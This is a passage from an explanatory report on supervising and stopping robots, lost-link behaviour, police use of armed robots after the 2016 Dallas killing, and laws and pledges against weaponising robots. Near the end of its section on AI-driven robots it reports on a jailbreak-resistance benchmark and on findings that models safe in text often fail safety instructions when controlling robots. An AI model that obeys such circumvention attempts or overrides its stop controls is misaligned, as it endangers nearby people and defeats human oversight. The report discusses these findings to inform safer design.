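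Accounts differ on the main cause. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, by the US Army psychologist John Hawley, describes a mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) emphasises flaws in how the military acquires and develops software, while Horowitz and Kahn point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. These explanations are compatible, but if the software and the reliance on automated settings were at fault, retraining the crews would not have been enough.

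Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Patriots needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if they couldn't tell a missile from a plane. That seems right, because the coalition controlled the sky, but stricter rules would have made Patriot crews slower to defend themselves against a real anti-radiation missile.

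A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### What helps, and what it costs

The table applies six remedies to the operator who receives three requests a minute and starts with a load of 125%. The size of each change is an assumption.

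| Remedy | Example | New load | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer robots | Half the team, so half the requests | 63% | The team covers less ground, or the army needs a second operator |
| Slower tempo | At most 100 requests an hour | 69% | Some targets escape |
| Grouped approvals | The operator examines three requests together in 40 seconds | 67% | One mistake can authorise three attacks |
| Better display | Each request takes 14 seconds | 70% | The operator may see less of the evidence |
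| Training | The operator catches more mistakes but works no faster | 125% | Training takes time and leaves the load unchanged |
| Forced pause | The operator must wait 10 more seconds before approving | 175% | The queue grows faster |

Forced pauses put an overloaded operator further behind unless requests also come more slowly. If each request takes 35 seconds and the operator is busy 70% of the time, they can handle only 72 requests an hour. The operator also needs something useful to do during the pause. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people question the machine's output and check it independently. For example, the software could hide its own identification until the operator has entered one.

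Better displays can improve operators' awareness. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps make it hard to keep a coherent picture of a drone fleet, and offers a mixed-reality model of the area instead. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compared three set-ups with eight pairs of operators. A shared display helped partners stay aware of each other's work, and sitting together helped them regulate their workload.

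But a display that looks helpful can make supervision worse. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Grouping works well for movement orders, as the OFFSET trials showed, and may suit an attack on a line of tanks that an officer has identified. It is a poor way to approve attacks on several people, because one of them may be surrendering.

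Using fewer robots or a slower tempo is the most dependable remedy, since neither requires the operator to become faster or more vigilant. Software should enforce any cap on requests, because commanders will be tempted to lift it in a crisis, when mistakes are also most likely. The software should also treat expired requests as refused. Missile defences can't operate at a slower tempo, so Coyle's remedy of restricting what they may fire at makes more sense for them.

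To decide how many robots each person on a real team can supervise, a deployer should time the people who will do the job while they supervise several robots at once. Figures from the manufacturer's engineers may be misleading. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) watched 27 people supervise a simulated robot in tunnels and found that novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to.

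The deployer can then calculate how many robots or requests an operator can handle while keeping the load below 70%. To test that number, the deployer should have several robots fail together near the end of a long shift while another makes a serious mistake without raising an alert. If the operator misses that mistake, that operator has too many robots or the robots have too much freedom.

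## Building the means to stop, take over and recover a robot

An operator who notices a mistake in time still needs a reliable way to stop the robot. Machines respond to a stop button in different ways, and the wrong response can injure the person the button is meant to protect.

### What a stop command does inside the machine

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. The table is based on Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, which explain how these two robot arm makers apply the categories.

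| Category | What the robot does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Doesn't need a working controller | Hard on the brakes, and the robot needs a full restart |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then loses power | Stops in an orderly way | Relies on the controls for another moment |
| 2 | Slows down under control and keeps its power | Can hold a load and resume quickly | Still has the power to move |

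A category 0 stop can also make an arm leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls develop a fault. The second use makes sense because faulty controls may not slow the arm down reliably.

On Universal Robots' arms, the red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. A light curtain or scanner that detects someone too close triggers a category 2 stop, which the company calls a safeguard stop. Under the international standards, an emergency stop has to end with the power off, so a category 2 stop doesn't qualify.

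A robot needs both an emergency stop button and safeguards such as presence sensors. The button works only if somebody sees the danger and presses it in time. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a page from an industrial robot manual, therefore warns that an emergency stop is no substitute for safeguards.

### Keeping the stop path away from the software

A stop button that only sends a message to a delivery robot's navigation program won't stop the robot if that program freezes while the wheels are turning. The button should instead cut the motor power through its own circuit. In a common design, two separate wires carry current through the button to relays that keep the motors on, and pressing the button breaks both circuits. A severed wire or loose plug also stops the robot, because the motors can run only while the current flows.

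Universal Robots' stop functions are certified to "Performance Level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million operating hours. A hundred robots running all year would average fewer than 0.9 such failures in total (100 × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,000,000). Such a failure goes unnoticed until someone needs to stop the robot, so operators should test the stop button regularly.

A robot on the street can't be controlled by wire, and a radio command to stop may never arrive. A safer method is to send a "keep going" signal several times a second and have the robot stop when the signal ceases. Spot's software stop works roughly this way. The disadvantage of this method is that any long radio dropout also stops the robot.

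A controlled stop still needs software to slow the robot down. A separate safety controller can monitor its speed during braking and cut the power if the robot doesn't slow quickly enough.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Humanoids and four-legged robots need constant active control to keep their balance, as Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* points out. If a stop button cuts power to a 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the robot's fall releases about 600 joules, roughly as much as a ten-kilogram toolbox dropped from six metres. The person who pressed the button may well be close enough to be hit.

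To keep a legged robot from falling when it is stopped, the usual method is a category 1 stop, in which the robot sits or kneels before its power goes off. Spot accepts either this command or one that cuts power immediately. But kneeling takes time and depends on the balance software, which may have failed. Leaving the robot standing with its power on also avoids a fall, but this doesn't count as an emergency stop under the international standards, and a faulty robot could start walking again.

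No way of stopping a robot is safe in every case. A reasonable design would have the robot try to kneel while a separate controller supervises, and would cut the power if the robot hasn't settled within a fixed time or moves in the wrong direction. People should stay beyond the distance the robot can reach when it falls, which for a humanoid is at least its own height.

### How far a robot travels after someone presses stop

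A robot moving at speed v covers v × t metres during a delay of t seconds. If it then brakes at a metres per second squared, it needs another v²/2a metres to stop:

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, about a brisk walking pace, travels about 1.3 metres before it stops, given a reaction time of 0.5 seconds (0.75 metres) and braking at 2 m/s² (0.56 metres). Another half-second of radio delay adds 0.75 metres.

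The person in danger may also be walking towards the robot. Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. In the first example, the person would cover two metres in the 1.25 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the robot has to start reacting when they are at least 3.3 metres apart.

| Situation | Robot travels | Person walks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, 0.5 s delay | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 3.3 m |
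| The same with 0.5 s of radio delay | 2.1 m | 2.8 m | 4.9 m |
| Half the speed, with the radio delay | 0.9 m | 2.2 m | 3.1 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 0.5 s delay, half the braking on a wet pavement | 1.9 m | 3.2 m | 5.1 m |

Halving the speed more than makes up for the radio delay. A remotely driven robot should therefore measure the delay on its link and lower its top speed when the delay grows. Wet pavement is the worst case in the table, so a team that tests only on dry concrete will set the gap too small.

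These figures leave out the time a human needs to notice the danger. If an operator watching several robots takes three seconds to look at the right screen, the robot travels another 4.5 metres. A remote stop button is useful for ending a bad situation, but sensors on the robot have to prevent most collisions.

### What to do when the link is lost

When a robot loses its link, it should enter a safe state, one chosen so that it harms no one. Which state is safe depends on where the robot is and what has just happened. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually sensible for a car in trouble, but the software had misjudged the collision.

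The main choices are to hold position, return to base, land, disarm or self-neutralise. Disarming makes the weapon safe until a person arms it again, while self-neutralising disables it permanently.

| Response | On a street | In a warehouse | In combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Fine on a wide pavement, dangerous on a crossing | Usually best, unless the robot blocks an exit | The enemy can destroy or capture the robot |
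| Return | Keeps the pavement clear, but the robot crosses roads unsupervised | Works along marked routes | Saves the robot, but may lead the enemy to its unit |
| Land (drones) | Needs a place without people | Works if there is a marked pad | Avoids a crash, but the enemy may recover the drone |
| Disarm | Not needed if unarmed | Not needed if unarmed | Prevents unsupervised attacks, but lets a jammer silence the weapon |
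| Self-neutralise | Not needed if unarmed | Not needed if unarmed | Leaves no live weapon behind, but can't be undone |

When a robot on a street loses its signal, the best response is often a series of steps. A remotely driven delivery robot might slow down after half a second without a signal and stop after two seconds. If it has stopped on a crossing, it could then roll slowly to the nearest waiting place that the operator approved before the trip. A robot that normally steers itself can tolerate a longer gap. In a warehouse, simply stopping is easier to justify because the public stays out and a worker can walk over to the robot.

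Combat is harder because the enemy may jam the link, and robots that disarm when they lose it are easy to defeat. But a robot can keep navigating without being allowed to choose new targets. With its weapon locked, it could keep observing or fly home without relying on satellite signals, though it would be less useful than a robot that could still fire.

Weapons in their last seconds of flight are an exception. If a person chose a tank as the target and the link fails just before impact, diverting the missile might drop it on a house. Before launch, the planner should set the point in the flight after which the missile continues even if the link fails, and should make that point as late as possible.

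The December 2025 UN draft listed timely deactivation or a self-disabling mechanism among its measures, and mine law shows how to make such a requirement measurable. Under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, at most one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. A back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A buyer of loitering munitions could demand similar failure limits over much shorter periods. The weapon should neutralise itself only once it is on the ground or out of energy, since otherwise a brief signal dropout could destroy a whole fleet.

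### Taking over and starting again

Someone standing beside an industrial arm can take over with a handheld controller. The arm moves only while the controller's three-position enabling switch is half pressed. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because frightened people may do either. In the usual manual mode, the arm's speed is limited to 0.25 m/s. With the delay and braking from the earlier example, a robot moving at that speed stops within 14 centimetres.

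Remote takeover is riskier, because the new driver sees the scene through cameras and with a delay. The robot should normally slow down or stop first, then show the driver its speed, its current task and why it asked for help. It should also ignore the joystick until the driver has centred it, so that a stick left pushed forward doesn't drive the robot into someone. On a slow link, it may be safer for the person to choose between routes while the robot steers, much as Waymo's remote agents advise the car without driving it.

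Someone may still be trapped after a robot stops. Brakes that lock when the power goes off can hold the robot's arm against a person's chest, so rescuers need a way to release or push the joints without restarting the motors. Staff should practise this so they don't have to look up the brake release in a manual while a colleague is pinned.

Releasing the emergency button should make a restart possible but never set the robot moving. A person should start the robot with a separate action, after finding the cause of the stop and checking the area. The software must discard orders that were waiting when the robot stopped, and work out the robot's position again because somebody may have moved it. The robot's first movement should be slow.

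A safeguard stop can have a looser restart rule. Universal Robots allows its arms to resume automatically or only after a manual reset. Automatic restart is reasonable if the scanner covers the whole danger area. If a person can step past the scanner and stand behind the arm undetected, the robot should wait for a manual reset.

### What the civilian rules require, and from when

Most of these features appear in civilian standards and EU law, but some of the rules are unfinished or don't apply yet.

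| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Published in 2025, and voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Still in development |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machinery sold in the EU | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

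ISO 10218 requires an emergency stop and a separate protective stop for connecting safeguards. The 2025 edition also incorporates guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including how to calculate the distance to keep between robot and person. But the standard assumes the robot won't fall over.

BSI, the British standards body, argued for a new standard because the existing ones didn't fully cover balancing robots. ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta, a supplier taking part. ISO had reached a committee draft by mid-2026. The standard will cover legged and wheeled robots in industrial environments, so it won't apply to humanoids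 in shops or homes.

American users of industrial mobile robots have more immediate guidance in ANSI's R15.08 standards. ANSI lists a 2026 addition that sets out what users must do to operate these robots safely on a particular site. Earlier parts cover manufacturers and the firms that install the robots.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, is the most useful of these rules for mobile robots. It requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, that person must receive alerts about danger and enough information to see how the machine is operating and moving. The supervisor may remotely start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area, in person or on a screen. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not operate. Read literally, that last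 rule would prevent a delivery company from letting its robots finish their rounds after losing contact with the control room.

Article 14 of the AI Act is broader and less precise. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The same agreement leaves AI in machinery largely to the Machinery Regulation, which will therefore set the duties for many robot makers.

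The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially built for the military or police, so neither law helps much with armed robots. An army that wants a separate stop circuit, a maximum stopping distance and a tested response to a lost link should require them in the purchase contract.

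### Robots run by general AI models

A safety scanner can measure how close a person is but can't detect that a cup on the table contains bleach. A robot that follows spoken requests needs some understanding of such dangers, and developers try to provide it through written rules of behaviour, sometimes called a constitution. The AI model receives the rules as text and checks a proposed action against them before the robot moves.

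In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically from real-world data. Their method then amends the rules to add nuance. For example, a rule against touching people might gain an exception for handing a patient a walking stick. To test the rules, they built the ASIMOV benchmark from images and hospital injury reports. The best generated constitution reached an 84.3% alignment rate with human preferences, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution. That is useful for avoiding many foolish actions, but the model's judgement was still wrong by the benchmark's standard in nearly one case in six.

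The rules are therefore only one layer of protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If three safeguards each miss one danger in ten and fail independently, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same camera and mud covers the lens, they fail together. At least one safeguard should use a different sensor and different software from the others.

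In the Gemini Robotics 2 system of July 2026, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and passes each step to another model, which turns it into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this arrangement. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. These tests are useful because a robot that asks before acting on a doubtful order may never need an emergency stop.

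Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 can also halt a humanoid when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. They also report that it did better than its predecessor and other leading models on tests of detecting people and following safety instructions. But in a separate test of finding the exact moment something happens in a video, its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. Although this test doesn't measure how fast ER 2 stops a robot, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.4 metres in 0.96 seconds, more than the whole stopping distance in the earlier example.

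Google DeepMind described a similar feature in an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends pairing the model that moves the robot with a reasoning model and with separate safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. A deployer should treat the model's stop as a helpful extra and rely on the certified scanner and stop circuit for safety.

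The newest test in the series, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 and measures whether robots resist instructions meant to get around their safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company gave resistance rates of 99.5% for its Gemini 4 Argon model and 82% for ER 2, but did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark. Google described Argon as a simulation engine that helped develop its robots, so the higher figure doesn't show how well a robot on a factory floor resists such instructions.

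General AI models can still fail to follow stop or safety instructions. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that models that are nearly always safe in text are much less safe when they control a simulated robot.

The model should therefore have no means of disabling the stop circuit, raising the speed limit or resetting the robot after an emergency stop. It may send requests for these actions, but a person or a separate controller should decide whether to allow them. Engineers can check this separation by disconnecting the model's computer while the robot is moving at full speed and measuring how far it travels before it stops.

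## Keeping police and commercial robots unarmed

A stop button does not protect people if the person controlling it wants the robot to kill. Police in Dallas used a robot to kill a person in July 2016, and American lawmakers have argued about armed police robots ever since.

### Dallas, July 2016

After a protest march on 7 July, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old former army reservist, shot and killed five police officers and wounded nine more officers and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Police cornered Johnson in a community college and negotiated for at least two hours without success. Good Morning America reported that he hinted at explosives in the building. The bomb squad then loaded a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot with about a pound of C4, sent it in and detonated the charge, killing Johnson. Har and Lauer (2022) noted in *San Francisco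 police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* that Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot.

Human control was about as complete as it can be. Officers steered the robot and detonated the charge, and the police chief, David Brown, told CNN "I approved it", according to The Washington Times (2016). People still disagreed about whether the killing was right. The Dallas Observer recalls that news outlets asked whether police had denied Johnson due process and whether a robot with a bomb was the same as a police rifle.

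Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016) reports that Brown considered it too dangerous to arrest or shoot Johnson and said that Johnson would have hurt more officers. Johnson was wounded and cornered, however, and a robot could have watched the hallway while officers waited at a distance. Waiting would also have carried risks, because Johnson was still armed and might have had a bomb. The dispute depends on how long police could have held the building safely, which we can't determine from knowing who controlled the robot.

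The plan was also improvised. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found no sign in 12 pages of records that the department had ever considered arming the robot. Rigging it took 15 to 20 minutes, according to Newshub's *Dallas police chief defends use of explosive robot* (2016). In body-camera footage described by the Dallas Observer, officers discuss a back-up in case the robot "goes down again". If it had broken down on the way, a live bomb would have been stuck in the building. Whatever one thinks of Brown's decision, a department should decide before an emergency whether its robots may be armed.

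### When police may kill

Police may kill in far fewer situations than soldiers. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of their status, even when they are asleep, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police use of force, officers may intentionally kill with firearms only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". This means that someone's life must be in danger and that less forceful methods would not be enough to protect it.

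American constitutional law is looser. Courts ask whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable in the circumstances, and force can meet that standard without being a last resort. Some states are stricter. California, for instance, allows deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend human life.

Sending a robot instead of an officer removes one of the main justifications for shooting. *Governing* points out that police may use force to protect themselves, but a robot "doesn't have to fear for its life". Suppose a man with a knife is alone in a locked room. An officer who enters may have to shoot him in self-defence. If a robot enters instead, he can only damage the robot, so police have no good reason to kill him. They might still have a reason if he were holding a hostage.

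An armed robot could therefore be lawful in a siege, but only when someone is threatening other people and officers can't stop the threat by safer means. A department that buys one for such cases may be tempted to use it in others.

### San Francisco's reversal

In California, a police department's governing body, usually a city council or county board, must approve a written policy at a public meeting before police acquire military equipment or use it in a new way. The 2021 law that requires this, Assembly Bill 481, counts remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones as military equipment even when they are unarmed. It also required police to list their military equipment and what they used it for, as Symon (2022) explains in *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*. Police must publish the draft policy at least 30 days before the hearing, and the governing body may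 approve it only if no reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe. Police must also report on the equipment every year.

The law doesn't ban armed robots, but it requires police to put any power to use them in writing. Dallas police had assumed they had that power. San Francisco's draft policy included robots as a way to use deadly force, and the city's Board of Supervisors approved it 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) called this use of robots "a last resort option" for extreme circumstances.

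The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned of "mission creep", in which police start using equipment meant for emergencies in everyday work, such as flying military-grade Predator drones over protests. After a week of demonstrations, the board voted unanimously on 6 December to ban deadly force by robot. One supervisor, Gordon Mar, had grown uncomfortable with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). A critic quoted by Symon said the supervisors didn't care if officers' lives were at risk.

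San Francisco's ban was provisional because the board sent the question back to a committee (OPB, *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now*, 2022). It covered only deadly force and did not rule out pepper spray or Tasers.

### Laws and proposals up to 2026

Most places in the United States have no laws protecting people from armed police drones and robots, but some do. Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (November 2026) that many Americans were realising that no laws protect them from these machines. A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator authorises it, but it doesn't cover ground robots. Illinois banned weapons on police drones in 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*.

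Other proposals have mostly failed or remained narrow. In 2021 two New York City council members introduced a fifteen-line bill that would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, or any robot in a way likely to cause death or serious injury. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other governments. A Massachusetts bill, described in Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*, would have banned making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons, and using robots to threaten or restrain people. It failed in the 2023–2024 session despite support from Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union.

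By 2025, New York State was considering a ban on weaponizing robots, with exemptions for police and the military, while a Montana bill would also have applied to local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

Atlanta took up the subject in October 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "autonomous warfare command". Council member Liliana Bakhtiari proposed the H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act and told Abusaid that Atlanta would not have robots with guns, "Full stop" (*‘Robots with guns’*, 2026). Ritchie's *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (2026) reports that the council halted armed robots at a heated session on 19 October.

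The Atlanta measure may be narrower than Bakhtiari's promise. Abusaid describes a ban on acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight, which wouldn't cover an armed robot driven by an officer. Bakhtiari says the measure would also ban drones that fire Tasers, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). But Tasers are designed not to kill, and an officer could fly the drone, so a court might disagree with Bakhtiari unless the text names such weapons.

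The table applies five of these measures to the Dallas robot and to a Taser drone flown by a police officer.

| Measure | Covers the Dallas robot? | Covers a police Taser drone? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City bill, 2021 | Yes | Yes, if "robot" includes drones |
| San Francisco ban, 2022 | Yes | No, unless it counts as deadly force |
| Illinois law, 2023 | No, because it covers only drones | Yes |
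| New York State bill, 2025 | No, because police are exempt | No, because police are exempt |
| Atlanta measure, 2026 | No, because a person controlled an ordinary robot | Its sponsor says so |

The oldest and shortest text does best because it covers both armed robots and harmful uses of unarmed ones.

Less-lethal drones are the more immediate issue. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused work on a Taser drone for stopping school shootings after a public backlash, but one of its executives was discussing such drones again in 2026. EFF reported in June that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to pilot its drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The drones are designed to distract attackers, crash into them or shoot irritants at them.

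Supporters can argue that a drone already in the school might reach a gunman before police do. EFF objects that the online demonstrations it saw mostly used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit people fleeing behind it. A school district should at least see a trial with harmless projectiles, moving people and realistic confusion. If the company's staff fly the drones, a police policy may not bind them, so the state would need to pass a law that does.

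Ordinary police drones are also spreading quickly. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American public safety agencies had federal waivers to send drones to emergency calls from fixed launch sites, according to TechSpot. These drones carry cameras, but a department that already has a fleet, pilots and launch sites would be able to add weapons much more easily than one starting from nothing.

### What the robot makers promised

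In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios that people had been trying to arm commercial robots in makeshift ways (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). The Robot Report noted that some robots in videos of such efforts came from companies that signed the letter.

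The companies added in the letter that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and "uphold their laws". This doesn't allow the signatories to arm their own general-purpose robots for the police. But it means they don't object to a police force using another company's bomb-disposal robot, so they didn't condemn what happened in Dallas. The pledge would also let a signatory design a robot specifically as a weapon, because that robot wouldn't be "general-purpose".

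Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* pointed out that the letter isn't binding, but Boston Dynamics backed the Massachusetts bill, which would have turned part of the promise into law. Even so, a company can't always control what happens to its robots after a sale. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed troops on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model.

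Boston Dynamics still sells unarmed robots to police, which the pledge allows. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *ICE Moves to Buy Robot Quadrupeds As Federal Police State Expands* that the US immigration enforcement agency was seeking robot dogs. The agency planned to spend $1–2 million on Boston Dynamics' Spot, according to Lawrence's *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans* (2026). Lawrence warns that the agency could mount guns or explosives on the robots. This is speculation, but it is physically possible because Spot can carry about 14 kilograms and the Dallas charge weighed less than half a kilogram.

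Other companies never made the promise. Ghost Robotics, an American firm, exhibited a robot dog carrying another company's rifle in 2021. Soon after the letter came out, Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) also reported on a Chinese robot dog that had a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone.

Skydio, a major supplier of drones to American police, has become more permissive about weapons. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation concluded that Skydio wouldn't stop any customer from doing so, though Bry had been asked only about the military. Either way, a police force shouldn't rely on a supplier's ethics, which can change with its management.

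### Ways to enforce a ban

| Means | Who can use it | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of sale | The manufacturer | They resell the robot, or arm it without telling the manufacturer |
| Remote disabling | The manufacturer | They keep the robot offline or replace its controller |
| Procurement rules | Councils, states and other public buyers | They accept gifts, borrow robots or add weapons later |
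| Export control | National governments | They buy through a third country or assemble common parts |
| Criminal law | Legislatures and prosecutors | They use a police exemption or hide the evidence |

Terms of sale work best against customers who need spare parts and software updates, which the manufacturer can withhold, and do little to stop someone who needs the robot to work only once. Remote disabling could act faster, but the manufacturer would first have to learn that someone had armed the robot. A hacker could also use the feature to shut down a fire service's robots during a rescue. Police may object to remote disabling for the same reason the Pentagon worried about Anthropic disabling its software.

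Public buyers have more power, especially before they depend on a product. In July 2026 a proposal to let Minneapolis police test Skydio drones failed on a 6–6 council vote, after residents submitted 165 pages of written testimony, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). The drones were unarmed, and opponents worried about surveillance, past police abuses and Skydio's ties to the Israeli military and immigration enforcement. The 75-day trial would have been free, so a rule covering only purchases would not have applied to it. Atlanta's measure sensibly covers equipment the city accepts as well as equipment it buys.

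Export controls can keep advanced robots away from some foreign forces, but they don't affect a police department that buys from a domestic supplier. Criminal law can deter private owners and manufacturers, and it is the only one of these measures that can lead to prison. But many bills exempt police, and prosecutors may be reluctant to charge officers they work with.

None of these five would reliably have prevented the Dallas killing. The department had received the robot through the Pentagon's 1033 programme, which passes surplus military equipment to police, so no manufacturer had reviewed the sale. The robot was unarmed when it arrived, and the manufacturer would have had at most 20 minutes to find out about the plan and disable the robot. A rule on how officers may use robots would have had a better chance, if the officers knew the rule and expected to be punished for breaking it.

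### A model police policy

The Policing Project, a research group at New York University, proposes a moratorium on police using robots to apply force. Its paper *Force* gives two reasons: police lack effective oversight and are often shielded from liability, and nobody knows enough about how such robots would affect people. *Force* also raises the concern that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them.

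Supporters of arming robots reply that a robot with a less-lethal weapon could let officers end a confrontation from a safe distance without using a gun. This could save lives if officers used the robot instead of shooting, but it could add injuries if they used it where they would otherwise have talked or waited. Until studies show which happens more often, a moratorium is the more cautious choice. The policy below covers both drones and ground robots. It draws on the group's proposals and fills some of the gaps in the laws above.

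1. *No one may use a robot, or anything it carries, to injure, kill or physically threaten a person.* This covers an improvised bomb as well as a Taser. The main objection is that a robot might someday be the only way to save a hostage. But the Policing Project knew of no other American police killing by robot since Dallas, and a written exception would encourage departments to buy and train for one. An officer who broke the rule to save a life could still explain that decision to investigators and a court.

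2. *The department may not buy, borrow, accept or build a robot armed for use against people.* Without such equipment, officers can't gradually start using it for lesser emergencies. Bomb squads may object because some of their tools could kill. They should keep those tools for use on suspicious objects, after clearing people from the area.

3. *A robot may not deliberately touch a person or block their way without consent, except in a rescue or to keep them from a hazard.* Even an unarmed robot can knock someone down or trap them against a wall. Police may say that blocking a door is gentler than tackling a suspect. That is a reasonable argument, but a robot can't easily tell when the person is panicking or needs to get out, so an officer should make the arrest.

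4. *A named officer commands each robot, and visiting agencies must accept these rules before the department works with them.* Otherwise a department could ask a neighbouring force to bring the armed robot that it may not own. The objection is that a city can't give orders to a federal agency. It can still refuse to lend officers, drones or launch sites to an operation that uses an armed robot.

5. *Only the elected council may change this policy, at a public meeting, at least 30 days after publishing the proposed change.* San Francisco's supervisors reversed themselves because residents could see what they had approved. A police chief may object that an emergency won't wait 30 days. That is the purpose of the delay, since the officers in Dallas had to decide under extreme pressure, and a council can consider the same case calmly in advance.

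6. *The department publishes every robot deployment within 30 days, and refers any injury or breach to an outside investigator at once.* Residents can't otherwise tell whether officers follow the other clauses. Police may fear revealing their tactics or exposing a victim. The department could withhold those details for longer, but it should still publish the date, the reason for sending the robot, the name of the commanding officer and whether anyone was hurt.

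## Checking whether control was real, and who answers for a death

When a robot kills someone, the organisation that sent it will usually say that a person was in control. To check this, an investigator has to reconstruct the attack, because policies and training manuals only describe what people were supposed to do.

### An investigator's procedure

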